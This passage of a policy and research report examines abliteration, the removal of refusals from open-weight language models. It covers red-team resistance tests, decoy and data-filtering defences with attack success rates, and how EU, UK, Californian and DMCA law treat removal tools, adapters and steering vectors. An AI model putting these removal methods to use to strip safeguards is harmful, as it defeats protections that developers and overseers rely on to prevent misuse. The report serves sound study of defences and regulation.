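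In July 2026 Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism called on every developer of leading open-weight models to try to remove its own model's safeguards before release and publish the results. If removal succeeded and the model was highly capable, he thought it might be right to restrict the release or not release the model at all. He argued that a competent team could run the test in a few weeks, and wrote that he knew of no developer that had published such a test for a major open-weight release.

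Hadley overlooked gpt-oss, if his words are taken literally. OpenAI tried to remove the model's refusals before release, succeeded almost completely, and reported this on release day. But Hadley was asking mainly about resistance to abliteration, and he has a point about that. OpenAI used further training with expensive internal software. It did not report whether a cheap tool would have worked, or how little effort would have been enough.

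The two kinds of test answer different questions.

| | Capability test, as for gpt-oss | Resistance test, as Hadley proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do after someone removes its refusals? | How hard is it to remove them? |
| Main measurement | Scores on dangerous skills | Refusals that remain after an attack, and damage to the model |
| Reassuring result | The skills stay below a set threshold | The refusals survive, or the model becomes useless |
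| What could overturn it | Better tools or further training | A new removal method |

Hadley would restrict a release only if the model's refusals can be removed and its capability is high, so he needs evidence of both. He also wants developers to test separately for terrorist misuse, which OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity tests only partly cover.

Regulators and customers would learn more from published resistance tests than from a refusal rate, but the tests could also mislead them. Casper and colleagues note that safeguards that survive one attack often fail against another, and that a lack of common standards encourages developers to add superficial protections that do well in evaluations. Independent testers have undone even protections designed to resist tampering, typically within a few hundred steps of further training. An attacker might still need only minutes and tens of dollars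 to undo protections that survived thousands of steps.

A capability test is safer to rely on than a model's resistance to having its safety training removed, because the test doesn't depend on attackers not knowing a particular method. Resistance becomes important when the test finds worrying capabilities, since the developer must then either withhold the model or find a protection that lasts.

### Filtering and rewriting the training data

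One way to make protection last is to change what a model learns before it learns to refuse. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some other biological data. To see whether this worked, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction in biological data. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the reduction apparently made little difference.

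Casper and colleagues cite several more successful experiments, in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, and suggest that the results depend on how the filtering is done. The protection seems more durable when developers filter a whole area of science than when they filter toxic language or examples of bad behaviour. But a model that can search the web may find the information that was filtered out. In one experiment, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model that has never seen dangerous material might also fail to recognise a malicious request.

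In October 2025, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues asked in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* whether changes to the training data also make refusals harder to remove. They compared versions of SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, and several popular open-weight models. They gave each of the ten models 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after abliteration.

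Filtering the data alone did not protect the refusals. The most robust version still refused most harmful requests after the attack. It combined filtered data with unsafe passages rewritten as educational text, labels marking harmful content, and examples of refusal. The researchers think this mixture spreads the signs of danger across more directions in the model, so some remain when one is removed.

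They call the result partial robustness, which seems fair because they tried only one simple attack that changes the model while it runs, and excluded attacks that train it further. The model is also tiny by current standards. gpt-oss-120b has almost 70 times as many parameters, and the same mixture may not work as well at that size.

### Two defences that use decoys

A defence from Microsoft is designed for the case where attackers do remove a model's refusals, and aims to make the resulting model unreliable. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to behave normally until someone removes their refusals. After that, they answer hazardous chemical and biological requests fluently but often get something essential wrong. A user who can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones has little reason to trust any of them.

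Russinovich tested the defence on eight models from five families, the largest with 122 billion parameters, and seven met the standards he had set in advance. After refusals were removed from those seven, an automated judge found a fatal flaw in 51 to 90 per cent of answers, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in the same models without the defence.

Russinovich does not claim that the defence prevents extraction. He combined many answers to the same request and recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3 per cent of requests on one 14-billion-parameter model, and for considerably more on some others. The defence does nothing against prompts that trick the unaltered model, and it is not meant to stop an attacker who already has correct information. It also fails if an unprotected copy of the model is public, so it can protect only new releases. He adds that safe use would need closer supervision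 of the false answers. A wrong procedure can also be dangerous, and a legitimate researcher who removes the refusals would presumably receive the same errors.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, September 2026) proposes a defence meant to preserve a model's refusals. It adds a strong decoy signal to the model, so that an automatic tool looking for the refusal direction finds and removes the decoy instead. The developer can add it to a finished model in about two minutes on one processor, without retraining.

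Across six model families, the standard attack then succeeded on fewer than 10 per cent of harmful requests. On Llama 3 8B, Heretic's success rate fell from 88.7 to 18 per cent, even when the researchers counted only the best of its 200 attempts. An attacker who knew about the decoy and adapted to it still succeeded 65 per cent of the time. A comparable attacker succeeded 58 per cent of the time against the best of the more resource-intensive defences they tested.

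Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy of the original model and does no further training. These assumptions limit the defence considerably, since further training takes few resources. A successful decoy would still deprive attackers of convenient automatic tools and force them to collect harmful examples again. That would deter some casual users but not a well-equipped group.

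### Comparing older and newer models

Developers may also have made refusals more durable simply by improving their training over time. The developer of a newer removal method, now Heretic's default, claimed that older methods increasingly fail on recent models. In November 2026, Young tested this claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* on five pairs of older and newer models. In four pairs, each model had roughly 22 to 32 billion parameters. In the fifth, the older model had 7 billion and the newer one had 4 billion.

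Young applied the older methods and the newer one in Heretic, with the same search budget and the same limit on how far each could change the model's ordinary behaviour. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model refused. The table shows the differences in refusal rate in percentage points, and a positive number means the newer model of the pair refused more.

| Older and newer model | Before removal | After the older methods, on average | After the newer method |
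|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

There is no general trend towards greater resistance. Olmo 3.1 withstood the older methods far better than its predecessor did, but it had no such advantage against the newer one. Gemma 4 kept almost none of its refusals after the newer method. This is a practical difficulty for Hadley's proposal, because a developer that tested Olmo 3.1 with only the older methods could have published a reassuring result that a test with the newer method would contradict.

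Many of the differences may be due to chance, since Young ran each method only once on the larger models. When he repeated ten runs on the small pair, the results had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points, so a difference for one method needs to exceed about 26 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Under another reasonable assumption about the variation, only Olmo's increase under the older methods remained clear among the four larger pairs.

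The results also depended on the type of request. Gemma's increase under the older methods came entirely from requests for malicious code, and the newer Gemma refused less on the other requests. Nobody checked the automatic judge's decisions by hand. Young also stresses that he measured what survives a fixed search, while an attacker could keep trying. Four of eight modified models that other people had already published refused less than his best version of the same original model.

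### When a published method adds little risk

The severe risk added by a removal method is roughly the number of additional people who obtain an altered model multiplied by the chance that each of them causes a disaster they could not have caused otherwise. In the earlier example, a published notebook gave 90 more people an unrestricted model. If the model gives none of them a new dangerous ability, the notebook adds no severe risk. If one person in 1,000 would use it to cause such a disaster, the notebook adds 90 × 0.001, or 0.09 expected disasters.

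Resistance to removal can lower the first number, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives developers little reason to rely on it. OpenAI's study concerns the second number. A published method therefore adds little severe risk if the altered model lacks the dangerous capability, whether people receive a checkpoint, an adapter or a tool. OpenAI's evidence suggests that gpt-oss lacked that capability in biology and cybersecurity as of August 2025.

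The condition can stop holding after release if someone trains the model further or connects it to better tools than OpenAI used. One model's result also doesn't carry over to the next. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace, and said that safe releases would then probably need new kinds of protection. If a developer publishes such a model and relies on its refusals, the first working removal method could add a great deal of risk, even if the method's author never releases modified weights.

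## What the law counts: models, copies, programs or information

Whether a law covers someone who publishes only a removal method depends largely on what the law regulates. A law about models may not cover them, however much risk the method adds. EU duties apply to suppliers of general-purpose models, a new British offence covers almost any file or service made for one criminal use, and a Californian bill that never became law dealt with copies of very large models. None of the three is mainly about refusal removal.

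### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, for free or for payment. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

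The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as likely to meet this test if it used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

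If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for a modifier is 10²⁵. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 2.8 million hours, or 317 years, to reach it. Arditi and colleagues needed about four processor-hours to find a refusal direction in their largest models.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing it took to train the original model, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The processor in the example would need about 9,300 hours to reach even the lower threshold.

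Much larger modifications would also stay below the threshold. The attacker in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss had at least a million dollars for computing, which buys about 556,000 processor-hours at $1.80 an hour. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours, so the one-third threshold is 700,000. Assuming similar processors and equally efficient training, this attacker could train a version specialised in biology or hacking without becoming its provider.

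The Commission chose computing as its measure because modifiers typically train a model on additional data, and the computing this takes grows with the amount of data and the size of the model. Removing refusals with a direction involves no such training. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the weights, so none of the computing for a steering vector counts. For models with systemic risk, it counts more, but still excludes purely diagnostic work such as evaluations.

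The one-third test is only indicative, and the European Commission accepts that each case needs its own assessment, so a regulator could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals changes its systemic risk significantly, even though it takes very little compute. But the Commission's own reasoning weighs against this. It justifies placing duties on large-scale modifiers partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect the risk, and any developer of an open-weight model can foresee that someone will remove its refusals. The Commission also rejects the argument that a highly capable model escapes the systemic-risk class because its developer has added safeguards. Under both positions, the original developer is left to plan for refusal removal, much as OpenAI did, and the person who removes the refusals has no duties as a provider.

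The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a model recalled from the market. It acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were likely to meet its test, and said it might change its approach as technology developed.

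### Does a vector place a model on the market?

Someone who supplies only a steering vector or a removal tool probably isn't placing a model on the EU market. The examples of market placement in the Commission's guidelines include uploading a model to a public repository, offering it through an API and building it into an app, all of which involve supplying a model. A vector can't perform any task by itself, so it doesn't meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, and a removal tool contains no model. The same reasoning probably applies to an adapter, although the guidelines don't discuss any of these files.

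A complete modified checkpoint is a model, but publishing one doesn't necessarily make the uploader a provider. Unless the change is significant enough, the original developer remains the only provider. Supply must also be in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude a hobbyist who gives a checkpoint away. When a developer uploads its own model to somebody else's repository, the Commission treats the developer as the provider, not the repository.

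A company such as Abliteration.ai clearly supplies a model commercially if it sells access to European customers, but it would still fall well below the one-third threshold if it had only removed refusals. It might have separate duties under the Act's rules for AI systems (the products that people build around models), depending on what the product is and how people use it.

The EU therefore treats the different forms of release nearly the same, because removing refusals rarely creates a new provider. Merging two models could be an exception. The Commission says that estimates of the compute behind a merged model should include the compute used to train the weights that were combined. Merging takes very little compute itself, but if this rule also applies to modifications, someone who merges one large model into another might count as a new provider.

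### Britain's word "thing"

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply "a thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Modified checkpoints, adapters and steering vectors are all information in electronic form, and a removal tool is a program, so the definition covers them all. Questions that matter under a licence, such as whether an adapter contains any of the original weights, make no difference here. It also doesn't matter that a small file is useless without the original model, because the offence extends to things that facilitate the creation of images.

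The government added services while the bill was in the House of Lords, through an amendment listed in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, welcomed the change on 2 March and pointed out that modern AI is often a cloud service and not just a program on a hard drive.

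The Act's purpose test is much narrower than its definition of a thing. Someone must have made or adapted the thing to create these images; the fact that a criminal could use it that way isn't enough. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise ordinary models for this use, for instance by training them on abuse imagery, and who sometimes sell the results. It also says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

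A removal tool such as Heretic appears to fall outside the offence because it has a general purpose, people mostly use it on language models, and the offence concerns only images. A person who adapts an image model specifically to create abuse images would commit the offence whether the result was a checkpoint or an adapter, and so would someone who knowingly supplied either.

The official website's 25 August 2026 version of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marks the provision as "prospective", meaning not yet in force, along with the equivalent offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. Ministers can bring them into force by regulation.

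### How to judge what a thing is for

The Act doesn't specify how a court should decide what someone made a thing for. A maker might claim an innocent purpose but advertise the file in a way that suggests a criminal one.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also contains a related offence of making or supplying a thing for use in creating fake intimate images of people, in force since 29 June 2026. A thing counts as made or supplied for that use if a reasonable person would think so in all the circumstances, so the maker's own account of its purpose doesn't settle the matter. The maximum sentence is three years, and possessing such a tool is not an offence under the section.

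A defendant can also avoid conviction by proving that he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without the subject's consent. A company that sells an image generator with working filters could cite them as evidence of such steps, whereas someone who had deliberately removed the filters would find the defence hard to use. The prosecution would still first have to show that a reasonable person would regard the tool as a generator of intimate images.

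The abuse-image offence has no reasonable-steps defence. People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, but this doesn't cover making or adapting one. People who received a generator without asking for it have a defence to possession if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover the investigation of crime, the intelligence services and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

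A hosting platform that stores a generator uploaded by a user commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. This leaves the initial judgement to whoever reports the file.

### Testing a model without committing the offence

The developers' practice of testing a model as if its refusals were gone is legally difficult for abuse images in the UK, because creating them is already illegal, even during a safety test. The Home Office acknowledged in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that the law either prevented companies from testing whether their models could produce such images or exposed them to significant legal risk.

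The government's solution was a power to authorise particular people to test technology, subject to conditions. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and breaking its conditions can itself become an offence. The defence depends on this permission, so an independent researcher can't rely on good intentions alone. This is stricter than GitHub's assumption of good faith in security research, but the material is also far more clearly illegal than most code on GitHub.

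### What the British offence leaves out

Some peers thought the purpose test was too narrow. Parallel Parliament records Lord Clement-Jones's complaint that the bill did not address general-purpose models that people could easily manipulate into producing the same images. He and three other peers proposed an amendment that would have required providers of online services, including language models, to assess this risk.

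Under the amendment published by the UK Parliament, a provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. Penalties could have reached the greater of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. The minister, Lord Hanson, had argued at an earlier stage that such a duty would burden the authorities and duplicate the Online Safety Act. Lord Davies, speaking for the Conservatives, asked what standard the providers' own assessments would have to meet. The abuse-image section, as enacted, contains no such duty.

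Even that amendment would have applied only to providers of services, so a person who published a removal tool for others to run on their own computers might have had nothing to assess.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* deals with written instructions separately. It extends the UK's existing offence of possessing a manual on sexually abusing children to cover advice or guidance on creating abuse images, including those made with AI. The Scottish version covers anything that records information "of any description", with a defence for people with a legitimate reason to possess it. These provisions were also not in force in late August 2026. They could apply to a guide without code or weights if it gives advice on this crime. A research paper on refusal in language models would not normally give such advice.

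### California's definition of a derivative

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill defined a "covered model derivative" to include four kinds of copy:

- an unmodified copy of the model;
- a copy changed after training in some way other than fine-tuning;
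- a copy fine-tuned with less computing than the bill's threshold for a new model, initially 3 × 10²⁵ operations;
- a copy combined with other software.

The bill counted the removal of safeguards against hazardous misuse among the changes people could make to a model after training. A checkpoint with its refusals removed would therefore have been a derivative, and so would a copy running with a hook and steering vector, even though its stored weights were unchanged. The bill thus avoided the distinction between changed and unchanged weights, which causes trouble in licences. But a derivative always had to be a copy of the model, so publishing only a vector, a removal tool or a paper would not have counted as publishing a derivative.

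The definition mainly extended the duties of the original developer, who would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused or materially enabled critical harm, such as mass casualties. The duty would have covered copies altered by strangers. Critics saw this as a serious burden on open-weight developers, who can't control those changes. Supporters could reply that the developer is the last party able to decide whether those copies exist.

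A person who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would also have become a developer. For an original model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that compute threshold is close to the EU's, which is a third of the original's training compute. Neither threshold is very relevant to refusal removal.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that the bill regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

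Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and mainly requires transparency from developers of the largest models. It has no separate category for derivative models. Developers must include the computing used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications when they calculate whether a model exceeds 10²⁶ operations. They must also publish a report before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. These duties apply to developers that use that much computing themselves, so someone who removes the refusals from another company's model doesn't acquire them.

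SB 53 keeps a little of the earlier wording in its definition of "deploy", which includes making a model available to others for copying, modification or combination with other software. The law regulates the developer's release of a model that others may combine with other software, but not that software.

### The federal focus on weights

The title of NTIA's 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, reflects the same focus on the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked for a report on the risks and benefits of making weights widely available. The order defined a dual-use model by its dangerous capabilities, even if the developer had added safeguards to block their use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and NTIA's report was only advisory.

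Weights were a sensible focus for NTIA's report on whether companies should release models, because they are expensive to produce and a government can identify the few companies able to train the largest models. Focusing on weights is less useful for deciding whether someone may publish a removal tool once the weights are public. NTIA's recommendation that the government monitor open models could still help if officials also tracked how quickly people removed each model's refusals.

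### When a court restricted the publication of code

American law has dealt with a program that removes a protection from files people already have. In 1999 Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted on his website the code of DeCSS, a program that decrypted the films on DVDs. Film companies had encrypted them so that only licensed players could show them. Corley didn't distribute any films. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which forbids offering technology "primarily designed or produced" to get around a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.

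The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to sites that offered it. Corley objected that the program was already widely available online. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but he thought accepting the objection would let people keep breaking the law simply because others were breaking it too. He was directly answering a form of the "already possible" defence, but his answer concerns legal duty and doesn't establish that the order kept DeCSS from anyone who wanted it.

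In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld the order. The judges agreed with Corley that the First Amendment can protect computer code as speech, because programmers read it and learn from it. But code also makes a computer do something, and in the court's view the DMCA restricted DeCSS because it could decrypt films, not because of any idea it expressed. The law therefore had to meet only an intermediate standard, and the court found that it did, because it served a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and didn't burden much more speech than necessary.

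The judges contrasted code with a blueprint or a recipe, which has no effect until a person understands it and decides to act. Code can produce its result almost at once for anyone who runs it. By this reasoning, an automatic tool for removing refusals is easier to restrict than a paper that describes the same method in equations. A notebook with runnable code, such as the one Arditi and colleagues published, falls in between. A steering vector is harder to classify because it does nothing by itself, but a reader also learns very little from a list of numbers, so its publisher may have a weaker claim that the file is speech.

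The decision does not mean that the DMCA already prohibits removal tools. The statute protects measures that control access to copyrighted works, and trained refusals don't do this in any obvious way. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read all of its weights, whether or not it refuses requests. The model would also have to generate the answer that a refusal prevents, so the refusal isn't controlling access to an existing work.

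The DMCA's definition of access control also involves something like a key. In ordinary operation, the measure must require information or a process, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A licensed DVD player had that authority, but no authorised user has a key that unlocks a model's refusals.

The DMCA fits better where a developer has trained a model not to reproduce copyrighted books or song lyrics. It also bans technology for defeating measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, and a publisher might argue that such a refusal is one of those measures. The argument would probably fail against Heretic, because it is a general removal tool that is not primarily designed to recover song lyrics. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a DMCA exemption for research on generative AI, partly because it was not persuaded that the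 DMCA was the obstacle to that research.

### Object, purpose and design

The table compares what happens when an outsider publishes each form of release. The entries for adapters, vectors and tools are interpretations, because none of the texts names refusal-removal files.

| Rule | Status | Modified checkpoint | Adapter or vector alone | General removal tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third test | Commission can fine providers since August 2026 | A model, but normally no new provider | Probably not a model | Not a model |
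| UK abuse-image offence | Not in force in late August 2026 | Covered if made for that use | Covered if made for that use | Probably not covered |
| UK intimate-image offence | In force since June 2026 | Covered if a reasonable person would see that use | The same | Probably not covered |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A derivative, if the original was large enough | Not a derivative until combined with a copy | Not a derivative |
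| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No duty for the outsider | No duty | No duty |
| DMCA | In force | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

Rules that depend on the object are easier to apply because an official can check how much computing someone used, or whether a file contains a copy of a model, without asking what the publisher intended. Honest developers can also work out their duties in advance. But a publisher can often change the object without changing the result. Under SB 1047, a person who replaced a modified checkpoint with a vector would have stopped distributing a derivative, although users could have recreated one in moments. A threshold based on computing also covers harmless changes that need a lot of it, such as teaching a model several new languages, but misses a change that removes every refusal with very little.

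Rules based on a release's purpose are harder to avoid by changing its form. Under the UK offence, publishing an adapter instead of a checkpoint gives no legal advantage. However, like GitHub's rule on projects that make banned material, the offence does not cover general tools, even those that criminals find useful.

The British offence can cover such a broad range of things because creating abuse images is illegal for almost everyone. Few other uses of a model without refusals are so clearly illegal. Using a program to attack a computer network, for example, may be a crime or paid work, depending on whether the network's owner agreed. A law against any "thing" made for attacking networks would therefore need wide exceptions for security work, which criminals would also claim.

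The DMCA suggests another approach, which is to judge a tool by the immediate task it is designed for, regardless of its users' ultimate aims. A new law could prohibit technology designed primarily to remove safety training. It would cover Heretic, despite its neutral documentation, and adapters and vectors made for the same purpose. Meta's licence already attempts something similar by contract, but a statute would also bind people who never accepted Meta's terms.

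Such a law would also apply to researchers. The 2024 notebook and the software package from Isaac and Gervais are both designed to remove refusals. The DMCA has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, and a law on refusals would presumably need similar ones. Legislators would then have to decide whether researchers may publish a working tool or only use one.

A law of this kind might also be harder to defend in an American court than the DMCA was. DVD encryption worked the same way for every film, which helped the government argue that the DMCA was content-neutral. Refusals, by contrast, depend entirely on content. Some block instructions for weapons, and others, like those Cyberey and Evans found in Chinese models, block discussion of Tiananmen Square. A law that protected every refusal would cover both kinds, and to protect only some, lawmakers would have to list the subjects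 on which people may not override a model's refusals.
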